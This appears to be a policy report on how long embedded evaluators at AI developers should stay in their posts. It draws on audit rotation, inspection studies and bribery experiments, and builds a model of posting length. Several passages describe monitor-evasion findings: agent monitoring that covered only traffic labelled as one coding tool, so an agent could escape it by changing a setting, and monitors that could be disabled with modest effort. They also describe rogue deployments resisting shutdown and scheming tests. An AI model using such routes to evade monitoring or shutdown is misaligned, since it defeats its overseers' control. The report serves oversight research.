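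The largest American study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), fits this pattern. The researchers used confidential PCAOB records from 2008 to 2014, when the names of American audit partners were not yet public. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the sample covered about 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes. The researchers found that audit quality did not decline on average as partners approached the five-year limit, and they found little evidence that new partners brought a useful fresh perspective.

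The working paper *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017) compares each client with itself in other years, so that lasting differences between companies don't distort the result. It examines accruals, restatements, going-concern warnings, reports of weak internal controls, fraud scores and inspection findings. The only clear change was that companies announced more restatements in the two years after a new partner arrived. The tests could detect a yearly change in accruals of less than 0.1 percent of a company's assets.

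In a less reassuring supplementary test, Gipper and colleagues found that serious failings found in the firms' internal inspections became about 0.8 percentage points more common with each year of a partner's tenure, against an average rate of 8.8 percent. The result falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and they urge caution. If the effect is real, though, the rate would rise by about 3 points between a partner's first and fifth years, more than a third of the average.

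Audit firms also work to make rotation harmless. Total hours rose in a new partner's first year and then fell, while fees dropped at first and recovered later. At large clients, the incoming partner seems to have "shadowed" the outgoing one, sometimes starting up to two years before taking over. The finding that quality did not dip therefore applies to well-staffed handovers inside a firm that kept its files and most of its team.

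About 38 percent of partner changes in the working paper came before the five-year limit. When an early change had no ordinary explanation, such as retirement or promotion, the preceding year's accounts were more likely to need restating, and inspectors were more likely to have found fault with the audit. Firms seem to remove some partners when an audit goes badly. That is probably good management, but it leaves a better group of partners in year five than in year one, which could hide some decline in audit quality over a partner's tenure.

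Biswas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 25,756 yearly observations of Australian companies, including many small ones that American studies leave out. Accruals did not change after a new partner took over, whether the change was required or voluntary, and they stayed steady throughout the partner's term.

Neither study shows that partners could safely stay longer. Both countries require partners to leave after five years, so there were no longer tenures to observe. The results are equally consistent with five years being short enough to prevent capture and with the possibility that partners would have stayed independent for 20 years.

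### When a rule forces the firm out

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, with a limit of nine years, split into three-year contracts. Lennox summarises a study by Cameran and colleagues of the changes between 2006 and 2009. New firms worked significantly more hours in their first year but didn't charge more. The study also found some evidence that clients' accounts were of lower quality in a firm's first three years than later in its term. Because Italian companies had to change firms in different years, the researchers could separate the effect of a new firm from that of a bad year for the economy.

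The evidence from South Korea, where firm rotation was in force from 2006 to 2009, is harder to interpret. Kwon and colleagues studied 12,463 yearly observations from 2000 to 2007. After the rule took effect, audit hours and fees rose in a new firm's first year, and clients made more use of accruals to raise reported profits. But auditors were no less willing to issue going-concern warnings, and companies were no more likely to narrowly avoid reporting a loss. Lennox adds that the researchers apparently did not account for differences between years, so general increases in 2006 and 2007 could explain the higher hours and fees.

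In Spain, audit quality did not change after the government abolished mandatory firm rotation in 1995. This is unsurprising, because the first compulsory changes were not due until 1997, so no company had ever been forced to change its audit firm.

Harris and Whisenant, whose work Lennox also reviews, may have found both a benefit and a drawback of firm rotation in the same data. The quality of accounts in Brazil and South Korea improved after the two countries made rotation mandatory. But in those countries and Italy, quality was lower in the years just before and after a forced change than in the rest of a firm's term. One explanation is that a firm with a limited future at a client has less reason to please it, but knowledge is still lost when the firm changes. A study of first-year audits alone would show the loss of knowledge but not the gain in independence, which would be spread over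 the whole term.

New audit firms also seem to have a difficult start in countries that don't require companies to change firms. In the American data, a new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's internal controls, perhaps because it brought fresh eyes. But PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find that it had gathered too little evidence. In Australia, accruals improved from the second year after a change of firm. Companies chose these changes, so some of the difficulty may come from the kind of company that switches.

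The European Union's rule should provide a better test, but its deadlines make it slow to evaluate. Companies whose auditor had already served at least 20 years in June 2014 could not reappoint that firm after June 2020, and those whose auditor had served 11 to 19 years had until June 2023. The first group reached its deadline during the pandemic, when auditors often could not visit their clients and many companies' accounts were unusually uncertain. The second group has had only a few annual audits since its deadline. In countries that allow 20 years after a tender, many companies won't have to change until the 2030s. An evaluation from 2024 to 2026 can measure the early costs of changing firms, but it provides much less evidence on whether auditors become more independent over a full term.

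### What the first year costs

GAO surveyed audit firms and large companies to estimate the cost of forcing a company to change audit firms. The first year's audit would cost the audit firm 21 to 39 percent more than a normal year's. The firm would also spend 6 to 11 percent of its first-year fee on marketing. The company would spend 1 to 14 percent of that fee on choosing an auditor and 11 to 39 percent on helping the new auditor understand its business.

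At the low end, the total is 1.21 × (1 + 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.11), or 1.43 times the cost of a normal year. At the high end, it is 1.39 × (1 + 0.11 + 0.14 + 0.39), or 2.28 times. These totals give GAO's range of 43 to 128 percent in extra first-year costs. Spread over a ten-year term, the extra cost is 4 to 13 percent a year, and over a five-year term it is 9 to 26 percent.

These estimates reflect the expectations of people who mostly opposed the rule, and GAO presented them only as an illustration. Audit fees at the large companies GAO sampled averaged 0.04 percent of operating costs, so even the highest estimate would add only about 0.05 percent to operating costs in the year of the change.

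Lost knowledge is a more serious problem. More than 83 percent of the audit firms and large companies that expressed an opinion said a new auditor needs at least two or three years to become familiar with a client. About 79 percent thought the risk of a failed audit was higher in those early years.

The end of a term may also be risky. About 59 percent of audit firms said they would probably move their most knowledgeable staff to other clients as a compulsory change of firm approached. Lennox and colleagues found the opposite among departing Chinese partners, probably because a departing partner stays at the firm and has to face the successor, while a departing firm is about to lose the client and wants to impress other clients.

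### What carries over to embedded overseers

The year limits in the audit rules do not carry over to embedded overseers, because auditors spend so little time with each client. In the American data, the median lead partner spent 293 hours a year on a client between 2012 and 2014, which comes to 1,465 hours over five years, or less than 37 full-time weeks. An embedded overseer working full time would pass that total within nine months. Someone who worked full time throughout METR's eleven-week posting at Anthropic would have spent as many hours there as the median partner spends on a client in a year and a half. Friendships don't grow in strict proportion to hours spent together, and partners at the largest clients put in far more time. Even so, a five-year limit would allow an embedded overseer much more contact than it allows an auditor.

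Another difference is that auditors depend on fees from the company they judge, while METR takes no payment from AI developers. The main economic argument for firm rotation is that it limits how many years of fees a firm can lose by angering a client. GAO's survey suggests that the effect is modest. About 28 percent of audit firms said their partners faced moderate or stronger pressure to keep a client, and about 18 percent expected that much pressure under compulsory rotation. The argument applies to METR only through its need for access. That need could still be strong, since an evaluator has few other companies to turn to, while a large audit firm has thousands of possible clients.

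The reassuring American results on partners are also a poor guide to AI evaluation. Gipper and colleagues suggest that partners may have stayed careful partly because of scrutiny from investors and PCAOB inspectors and the risk of lawsuits. No public inspector re-examines an AI evaluator's files, and shareholders are unlikely to sue an evaluator that misses a danger. The Chinese evidence suggests that rotating individuals does more good where legal checks are weak but little where a few organisations dominate. Both conditions currently apply to AI evaluation.

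Large companies told GAO that they would consider only the four biggest audit firms, so compulsory rotation could leave them with one or two real choices. AI developers have even fewer experienced evaluators to choose from, so anyone who proposes replacing an evaluation organisation has to consider that its successor may be much less capable.

If audit partners have to stay away from a client only briefly, a company that dislikes a strict new partner may wait for the old one to return. China lets partners return after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that the old partner was more likely to return when the client had faced larger audit adjustments just before the two years were up, and that returning partners tended to treat their former clients more favourably. An AI developer that can approve or refuse each evaluator could likewise wait for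 a former evaluator to become available again.

China's record of profits before the audit may be the most useful thing to borrow, because it lets outsiders see what the auditor changed. Developers could deposit the first draft of each risk report with a third party, and evaluators could deposit their first list of objections. If an issue then disappeared between drafts, as several did in METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, a later reviewer could check whether the company had fixed it or the evaluator had dropped it. The reviewer could also check whether the share of issues dropped changed as the evaluator's tenure grew.

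## Repeat visits by factory inspectors, and experiments on bribery

Most audit research counts the years an audit partner has served a client. Some studies of factory inspections come closer to measuring familiarity because they record whether the same inspector has visited the site before. They find that returning inspectors report slightly fewer problems, or that their reports predict future problems less accurately. Changing partners has a much larger effect in laboratory bribery games, but these games leave out most of what an inspector does.

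### Auditors who return to the same supplier

Clothing, toy and electronics brands rely on private auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. About 70 percent of the audits took place in China.

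The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. When at least one member of the team had audited the factory before, the team recorded about 6.2, or 4 percent fewer. The researchers compared each factory with itself and accounted for how many audits it had already had, so a general tendency for factories to improve cannot explain the difference. The auditing company said it assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, so it had no obvious reason to send returning auditors to factories that were about to improve.

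The effect is small and somewhat fragile. In two of the four narrower samples the researchers tried, it shrank to about 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. One of these samples left out each factory's first audit, which could not have a returning auditor. The other included only teams of two or more, where a newcomer may notice what a returning colleague overlooks.

The table compares the effect of a returning auditor with other estimates by Short and colleagues.

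| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The longest-serving member had six years at the auditing company, not two | 0.6 more |
| The team was all female, not all male | 0.35 more |
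| The team was mixed, not all male | 0.4 more |

Two extra training courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor, but experience matters more. If a rotation rule replaced a returning auditor who had six years' service with a newcomer who had two, the team would probably record fewer violations, because the lost experience would outweigh the benefit of a fresh look. Rotation helps only if the replacement is about as experienced as the person who leaves.

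Managers at several auditing firms told the researchers that sending the same auditor back could make an audit quicker and cheaper. Knowing the site improves the audit only if the auditor uses the time saved to check more of the site, and the firm doesn't just shorten the visit.

### What a fall in findings can mean

The average number of violations recorded at a factory fell from 9.1 at the first audit to 6.6 at the second, 5.4 at the third and 4.5 at the fifth. The researchers adjusted for the make-up of the audit team and the narrower scope of follow-up audits, and still found about 2.2 fewer violations at the third audit than at the first, a difference several times the effect of a returning auditor. Someone who watched one auditor's findings fall at one factory could easily mistake this trend for growing leniency. Some of the fall may not be real improvement, though, because factories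 can also learn to hide violations.

Findings alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose a factory has ten faults in its records and ten in its machinery. The current inspector knows records well and finds all ten faults there, but none in the machinery. A year later, the same inspector reports only eight faults. The table gives three possible reasons for the drop, and what a new inspector who specialises in machinery would report.

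| What happened during the year | Faults remaining | Old inspector reports | New inspector reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factory fixed two faults of each kind | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| The old inspector became less careful | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| The factory fixed two faults in its records only | 18 | 8 | 10 |

If the new inspector also reports eight faults, the factory has probably improved. But a report of ten could mean either that the old inspector had grown careless or that the factory had concentrated on what that inspector usually checked. A back-check of the records would distinguish between these, because it would find two missed faults if the old inspector had been careless and none otherwise.

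In Florida, a new restaurant inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, Jin and Lee (2018) found in *A Tale of Repetition*. They concluded that restaurants adjusted to what their inspector was strict about and that inspectors paid closer attention on a first visit, and they ruled out capture. An earlier version of the paper, Jin and Lee (2014), found a larger gap where the previous inspector had visited more often.

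This complicates the test that nuclear and bank regulators could run on their own records. If findings rise when a new inspector takes over, the previous one may have been honest and not friendly with the staff, but had stopped looking as hard. Rotation would still help in that case, but a second inspector or a different checklist might too.

Short and colleagues cannot separate these explanations either. They had no independent measure of conditions in the factories, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how a previous visit affects an auditor's decisions. They call for randomised experiments. These are rare in this field, but one in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a package of reforms for pollution auditors.

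### Investigators who return to medical-device plants

Product recalls are a better check on inspectors because inspectors' own reports do not determine how many recalls occur. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) studied 4,767 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical-device plants, along with 2,863 recalls over seven years. The FDA rates each inspection as calling for official action, voluntary action or no action. The researchers tested how well these ratings predicted a plant's recall hazard, the rate at which recalls occur over time.

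The ratings predicted recalls well overall, but they became unreliable as the same investigator returned to a plant. Whatever the rating, the recall hazard was also 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third. The third-visit figure is less certain because the data included only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

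The investigators did not become noticeably more lenient. According to Ball and colleagues' online appendix, another visit by the same person barely changed the odds of the harshest rating, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of nearly a fifth per visit. An FDA manager who tracked only how often each investigator gave that rating would probably have missed the problem, which may have been that returning investigators kept looking for the faults they had found before and overlooked new ones.

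The researchers also found no sign that the FDA sent the same investigators back to plants that were already in trouble. An investigator's experience at a plant was not linked to the plant's previous rating or recent number of recalls. Repeat visits were more common at plants whose devices needed the FDA's strictest form of approval, but the researchers controlled for this. The rise in recalls remained when they also controlled for lasting differences between investigators, so it was not caused by a few weak investigators making most of the repeat visits.

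The recall hazard associated with repeat visits depended heavily on whether another investigator had inspected the plant in between. In 73 percent of repeat visits, the same investigator had also carried out the previous inspection, and each additional visit of this kind was associated with a hazard about 22 percent higher. When another investigator had inspected the plant in the meantime, each return visit was associated with a hazard about 40 percent lower. More frequent visits to worse plants would not easily explain this difference. It suggests that an inspector's knowledge of a site can be valuable if someone else has inspected it in between, though the evidence for this is thinner because only 423 visits followed an inspection by somebody else.

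*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, estimated that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total. That would be true only if the repeat visits caused the extra recalls. Fewer recalls also don't always mean safer devices, since a company that recalls a device has found a defect and admitted it. Returning investigators might have made companies more willing to admit defects, which would raise recalls while making patients safer. But this would not easily explain why the ratings also became worse at predicting recalls.

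### Bribery games with fixed and changing partners

Inspection data rarely reveal deliberate favours, because both sides hide them. The economist Klaus Abbink, in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), tested rotation in a laboratory instead, after the German government had ordered it for officials in sensitive posts. His working paper, *Staff Rotation* (1999), describes the game. One player acts as a firm and the other as a public official, and each round has three steps:

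1. The firm can offer the official a bribe of one to nine talers, the currency of the game. If the official refuses, the firm still pays a fee of two talers.
2. If the official accepts, they receive three times the amount offered. There is then a 0.3 percent chance that both players lose everything they have earned and must leave the game.
3. The official chooses between two decisions. The honest one gives both players 36 talers. The harmful one gives the firm 56 and the official 30, and takes 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session.

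If the official accepts a six-taler bribe from the firm and then makes the harmful decision, both players finish the round with 48 talers, compared with 36 without a bribe. But the official would get 54 by keeping the bribe and deciding honestly. The official therefore has a reason to return the favour only if they feel obliged to or expect more bribes from the same firm.

Fifty-four people, mostly students in Bonn, played 30 rounds with a partner redrawn each round. Abbink compared them with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment using the same game. The instructions never mentioned bribery. The average bribe offer was 2.93 talers with fixed partners and 1.65 with changing ones, a fall of 44 percent. Officials made harmful decisions in 43.3 percent of rounds with fixed partners and 14.3 percent with changing ones, a fall of 67 percent. They were about as likely to accept a bribe when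 partners changed, but less likely to favour the briber in return.

Knowing that the game would end after 30 rounds did not stop the fixed pairs from trading favours. A posting with a distant end date is, for most of its duration, more like a fixed pair than a pair that changes every round. The experiment therefore supports frequent changes of overseer much more than it supports a long tenure limit, such as ten years.

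Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, made a similar comparison in both countries. Chinese and German officials returned favours less often when they played with strangers. German firms responded with fewer and smaller bribes, but Chinese firms did not cut back significantly. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, studied officials who had committed to returning any favour they accepted. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

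Across these experiments, rotation changed the officials' behaviour more consistently than the firms'. A developer might therefore keep offering favours to each new overseer, even if rotation made the overseers less likely to do favours in return. Anyone who judged rotation by whether the offers stopped could wrongly conclude that it had failed.

In Abbink's game, fewer harmful decisions can only mean that officials behaved better, because the rules fix the damage from each decision and the firm has no faults to repair. This avoids the problem of interpreting a fall in findings. But the same simple rules prevent the game from measuring the knowledge lost through rotation, since a new official understands the decision as well as an experienced one. Abbink notes that he left out the expense of training and the time people need to settle into a job. Players never learned who their partners were,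 so the results cover the exchange of favours but not friendship.

### From short visits to daily contact

A regulator cannot use these results to work out how many months an embedded overseer should stay. The effect of repeat visits must level off at some point. Otherwise, if each working day of METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic counted as another visit and raised the risk of a missed problem by 21 percent, as the second visit to a device plant does, the risk would be more than 10,000 times higher by the end. The inspection data contain too few long series of visits to estimate where the effect levels off.

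Familiarity could affect embedded overseers either more or less than visiting inspectors, because daily contact lets them get to know both the staff and the systems much better. An auditor on a third visit has still spent very little time in the factory, so studies of short visits may show the loss of attention but little of the site knowledge that could make up for it.

The 4 percent difference could understate the effect of familiarity on an overseer at an AI developer. Short and colleagues counted only yes-or-no violations that auditors interpret in the same way everywhere, and left out more contested subjects such as the right to organise. Kwak's account of cultural capture implies that familiarity has less influence on clear-cut questions than on contested ones.

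AI evaluation also has no equivalent of the FDA's recall data, so if METR raised fewer objections in each new review of Anthropic, readers could not check those reviews against a comparable record of later failures.

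## Setting the length of a posting

Nobody has measured how fast an overseer learns an AI developer's systems or loses independence there, so nobody can calculate the right tenure limit. A simple model can still show what the answer depends on and how much harm a wrong guess would do. For a broad assignment, the model suggests two or three years. Postings of a few months perform poorly in the model, while an error of a year either way usually does little harm.

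### A model of usefulness over time

The model is an invented illustration, not a published result. It treats an overseer's usefulness as site knowledge multiplied by independence. Site knowledge starts at zero and grows, while independence starts at one and shrinks. An overseer who knows nothing about the company is therefore useless, and so is a fully captured one:

usefulness at time *t* = (1 − e^(−*t*/τ)) · e^(−λ*t*)

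The learning time, τ (tau), is the number of years an overseer takes to gain 63 percent of the available site knowledge. They reach 95 percent after three times as long. The rate at which they lose independence, per year, is λ (lambda). If λ is 0.1, an overseer loses nearly 10 percent of their remaining independence each year and half of it in about seven years. If λ is 0.5, they lose half in less than a year and a half.

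When a posting ends, a newcomer takes over and starts from zero. The best length is therefore the one with the highest average usefulness over the whole posting. For a posting of length *T*, that average is

[(1 − e^(−λ*T*))/λ − (1 − e^(−(λ + 1/τ)*T*))/(λ + 1/τ)] / *T*

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer:

1. If the posting is several times longer than τ, learning uses up about τ years of work in total, which is a share τ/*T* of the posting.
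2. If λ*T* is small, independence falls in nearly a straight line, so the average loss is about λ*T*/2.
3. Average usefulness is therefore about 1 − τ/*T* − λ*T*/2. A longer posting shrinks the first loss and increases the second.
4. The two effects balance when τ/*T*² = λ/2, so the best length is about √(2τ/λ).

Because of the square root, a regulator whose guess for λ is four times the true value will set a posting half as long as it should be.

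With a τ of four months and a λ of 0.1, the best posting length is 2.6 years by the shortcut and 2.8 by the full formula. Average usefulness is 0.757 at the best length, 0.745 for a two-year posting and 0.744 for a four-year one, so both are within 2 percent of the best. But a four-month posting averages only 0.36, because the overseer leaves just as they are becoming useful.

### When knowledge goes out of date

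An overseer at an AI developer also has to keep relearning the site. Suppose site knowledge goes out of date at a yearly rate δ (delta). The overseer's knowledge then levels off at 1/(1 + δτ) of full knowledge, where new learning only replaces what has gone out of date. The effective learning time falls from τ to τ/(1 + δτ).

If τ is one year and δ is 1, the overseer can never know more than half of what there is to know, and approaches that limit twice as fast. With λ at 0.1, the best length for a posting falls from about 4.9 years to 3.4, because a newcomer catches up sooner and the experienced overseer has less of an advantage to offset their lost independence.

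The table gives the average usefulness of postings of different lengths in four cases.

| Assumptions | Best length | Average at best length | 4 months | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ 4 months, λ 0.1 | 2.8 years | 0.757 | 0.360 | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.744 |
| τ 1 year, λ 0.1 | 4.9 years | 0.606 | 0.146 | 0.502 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| τ 4 months, λ 0.5 | 1.3 years | 0.518 | 0.331 | 0.489 | 0.423 | 0.361 |
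| τ 1 year, λ 0.1, δ 1 | 3.4 years | 0.354 | 0.132 | 0.336 | 0.353 | 0.353 |

In the last case, extending the posting from two years to four hardly matters, but learning faster would help a lot. If better access cut τ from a year to four months, the ceiling would rise from 50 to 75 percent of full knowledge. At a company that changes quickly, an evaluator should therefore bargain harder over access than over the length of the posting.

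### How long evaluators take to learn a developer

Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. The few postings so far give only rough clues to how long that takes.

The first posting lasted three weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic in March 2026 and attacked part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher found several flaws that Anthropic had not known about. One was that the system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could escape monitoring by changing a single setting. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress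 Report* (2026), the researcher needed only modest effort to disable or fool the monitors.

With a τ of four months, someone has only 16 percent of the available site knowledge after three weeks. People may learn much faster when they study one system. Or the first outsider may find the easy flaws, and later evaluators will need to know more to find anything new.

In a second posting, after the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators used the extra visits to clarify questions and deal with limitations in earlier drafts. But the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some of the delay was therefore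 due to limited access and unreliable tools rather than the time needed to learn.

More time would not settle every question either. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic produced a central estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's own researchers, who had been there far longer, were also very unsure how to read much of the evidence.

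Auditing offers a rough comparison. Most audit firms and large companies told GAO that a new auditor needs two or three years to get to know a company. At the median hours for an American lead partner, that comes to only 15 to 22 weeks of full-time work. This would fit a τ of a few months, although the partner's team puts in many more hours.

A reasonable guess is that τ is a month or two for a narrow subject and four months to a year for a whole developer. If τ is one month and λ is 0.1, even a four-month posting averages 0.74. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI could therefore be long enough if each person concentrates on one subject.

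The full assignment is much broader. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims a developer must be able to make confidently: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests found no such tendency, the model never attempted it in internal use, and the company would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Checking these claims means learning about training data, test methods, internal deployment and monitoring. Apollo's six people can divide this work, and the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI gives them a head start.

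### How fast models and tools change

Charnock and colleagues describe internal systems that change continuously as developers start using new models, give them new tools and permissions, alter the monitoring and introduce new workflows. In the most extreme example, a METR researcher who spent three weeks at Anthropic found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, so the finding, though valuable, no longer described Anthropic's systems.

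Conclusions about risk last only slightly longer. In its first Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March 2026, METR found that AI agents inside the companies could not make a rogue deployment robust against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months". METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models came out on 5 November, 113 days later. If δ is 1, about a quarter of what someone knew about the company in mid-July was out of date by then.

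Other site knowledge stays useful through several generations of models. Examples include which team owns the monitoring code, how the company decides that a model is safe to use internally, and whose summaries need checking. So δ is probably well above 1 for technical details and well below 1 for knowledge of people and procedures. An evaluator who mainly tests models loses less by leaving early than one who studies how the company makes decisions.

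Fast change may also make a developer harder to learn. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If evaluators have to develop new tests as they go, τ rises along with δ, and the two have opposite effects on the best length.

Charnock and colleagues conclude from the speed of change that outside assessment should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This supports having an assessor there at all times, but it need not be the same person. They also suggest that evaluators could rotate between reviews, but do not specify how many months or years a posting should last.

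### How scarce evaluators are

The model assumes that a successor starts the day the predecessor leaves. If the post instead stays empty for *g* years, the best posting length becomes roughly √(2(τ + *g*)/λ), because a vacancy reduces oversight about as much as the same amount of extra learning time.

The NRC has taken about five months to hire someone. If a vacancy that long followed every posting, the best length would rise from 2.8 years to about four, with a τ of four months and a λ of 0.1. Average usefulness would fall from 0.745 to 0.617 for a two-year posting and from 0.756 to 0.664 for a three-year posting.

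Vacancies are a danger in AI evaluation. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to do embedded assessments, and expect them to have to take staff away from research and from testing models before release. METR, for example, already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rule that forced either company to change evaluators would leave it with few experienced alternatives.

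Demand could also grow quickly. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter urges every frontier developer to embed several organisations, and cites calls for embedded evaluation from the heads of five companies. If each of those companies hosted just one team of six, there would be 30 places to fill. Four-month postings would require 90 placements a year, two-year postings 15 and three-year postings 10. The same people could fill several short postings in turn, but they would have to learn a new company each time.

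The shortage may be of experienced evaluators more than of applicants. METR's progress report, which covers March to June 2026, mentions strong interest from candidates and new researchers from top PhD programmes. These recruits can learn, and Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time. But a newcomer who has never assessed a frontier model has to learn the profession and the company at once, so replacing an experienced evaluator with one would raise τ. A tenure limit adopted in 2026 should therefore be easy to shorten later, when there are more people to choose from.

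### What the model leaves out

The weakest input is λ, which nobody has measured at an AI developer. The closest figure comes from American audits, where Gipper and colleagues found that serious failings rose enough to lower the share of sound audits by just under 1 percent a year. A full-time overseer spends roughly six and a half times as many hours with a company as the median audit partner, so if the damage grew in proportion to contact, λ would be about 0.06. But the audit result was not statistically significant, and the damage may not grow in proportion to contact, so the calculation suggests only that 0.1 is not an absurd guess.

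The value of a tenure limit also depends on when overseers lose their independence. In the model, independence declines steadily, but one New York Fed supervisor saw capture set in within three weeks. If overseers lose most of their independence in the first weeks and little afterwards, a limit does harm, because each newcomer goes through the same steep loss while knowing less about the company. A limit is worth much more than the model implies if overseers stay independent for two years and then lose their independence quickly.

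A replacement may not arrive fully independent. If every newcomer starts with 80 percent of full independence, average usefulness falls by a fifth whatever the length of the posting, so the best length doesn't change. But if the first overseer was unusually independent and later ones come from the company's social circle, rotation is less attractive, and the evaluator should keep the first one for longer.

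Rotating staff also doesn't remove their organisation's dependence on access. METR's website names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and free tokens, and METR will still want access after an employee leaves. Suppose λ is 0.1, but half of the loss comes from the organisation and continues whoever holds the post. Rotation can then recover only the other half, and the best posting length rises from 2.8 years to about four. When most of the loss comes from the organisation, shortening its staff's postings gives up site knowledge and gains very little independence.

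The model also probably understates the danger of a captured overseer, because it scores one at zero, the same as having no overseer. A captured overseer who publishes a reassuring report may be worse than none, because the public and the company's board will relax. This is a reason to make postings somewhat shorter than the best estimate.

Finally, the model covers only one overseer at a time. Six overseers have the same average usefulness whether their postings end on different dates or on the same day, but a team that always left together would regularly lose everyone who knew the company, much as the New York Fed's JPMorgan team lost its knowledge through turnover before the London Whale losses.

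### Shorter or longer than in nuclear power

The model can reproduce existing limits. With a τ of one year, a λ of 0.05 gives almost exactly the seven-year limit that applied to nuclear inspectors until 2025, and a λ of 0.1 gives about the five-year limit for American audit partners. Regulators did not use this model to set those limits, but the comparison shows what would have to differ at an AI developer to justify a different limit.

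The clearest difference between nuclear plants and AI developers is that AI developers change faster, which favours a shorter posting. Reactors run for decades with much the same equipment, so an inspector's fifth year at a plant builds on the first four. At an AI developer, much of what an evaluator learned in the first year will be obsolete by the third.

Close contact also favours a shorter posting, but the comparison is less simple. AI evaluators have more daily contact with the company than auditors do, but resident inspectors also work at their plants full time. A resident can often check a valve or a pump against a written requirement, while an evaluator at an AI developer may spend weeks with the company's researchers trying to decide what an ambiguous result means, and is more likely to pick up their assumptions. The evaluator may also have arrived with friends among the researchers.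 Both would raise λ or lower the independence an evaluator starts with.

The shortage of qualified people and the difficulty of learning the systems both favor longer postings. The shortage is the stronger argument, since vacancies do obvious and immediate damage. The difficulty of the systems justifies a longer posting only if what overseers learn stays useful.

These considerations support a limit of years rather than months, but well below seven years. Limits of two and three years each come within 6 percent of the best average in three of the table's four cases. Two years falls 17 percent short where learning takes a year and knowledge lasts, and three years falls 18 percent short where independence disappears quickly. Two years is safer against rapid capture, provided that a competent successor is ready, but three is better if posts are likely to stand empty.

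Narrow assignments can be much shorter, and should end when the evaluator has answered the question. Charnock and colleagues discuss reviews that would run until the evaluators had completed certain tests or gathered enough evidence. To keep these reviews from dragging on, they suggest either setting a maximum length or requiring both sides to agree to any extension. The maximum is the better safeguard, because a developer that can veto extensions can send away an awkward evaluator who is close to a serious finding and keep an agreeable one.

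Any limit should also count earlier time at the same company. Otherwise an evaluator who joined every one-month round of a periodic exercise, such as METR's Frontier Risk Report, would never reach the limit.

An evaluator who started at Anthropic in August 2026 would not reach a two-year limit until August 2028, which leaves time to replace some of the guesses with data. Evaluators could record how many weeks each person took to make a first independent finding, how often they still had to ask staff where to find something, and how many of their notes about the company's systems were still correct six months later. These records would give usable estimates of τ and δ at almost no expense. Estimating λ would be harder, because someone outside the posting would have to re-examine a sample of each overseer's judgments from early and late in their stay.

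## Deciding who rotates, handing over and checking earlier work

A tenure limit sets when a posting ends, but someone still has to decide who leaves and how much of their knowledge they pass on. An evaluation organisation with a team inside an AI developer can replace the members one at a time or replace only the team leader. Another organisation can also take over the whole assignment, or the team can stay while a second organisation checks its work from outside. For a broad assignment, it is probably best to replace members one at a time and have a second organisation re-examine some of their judgments.

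### Four choices and what each costs

The table assumes a team of six, three-year terms and three-month handovers. The team's ordinary work over three years is then 18 person-years.

| Choice | What it weakens | What it leaves in place | Extra work in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace members one by one | Personal familiarity, and some of the company's way of seeing | The organisation's attachment to its earlier judgments | 1.5 person-years |
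| Replace only the leader | The leader's own familiarity | The familiarity and assumptions of the other five | 0.25 person-years |
| Replace the organisation | Familiarity, shared assumptions and attachment to earlier judgments | Fear of losing access, if the successor also needs the company's consent | 1.5 person-years, plus the search for a successor |
| Add a second organisation with one full-time reviewer | Attachment to earlier judgments, and shared assumptions | The on-site team's friendships | 3 person-years |

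None of these choices does much about an overseer's hope of a job at the company.

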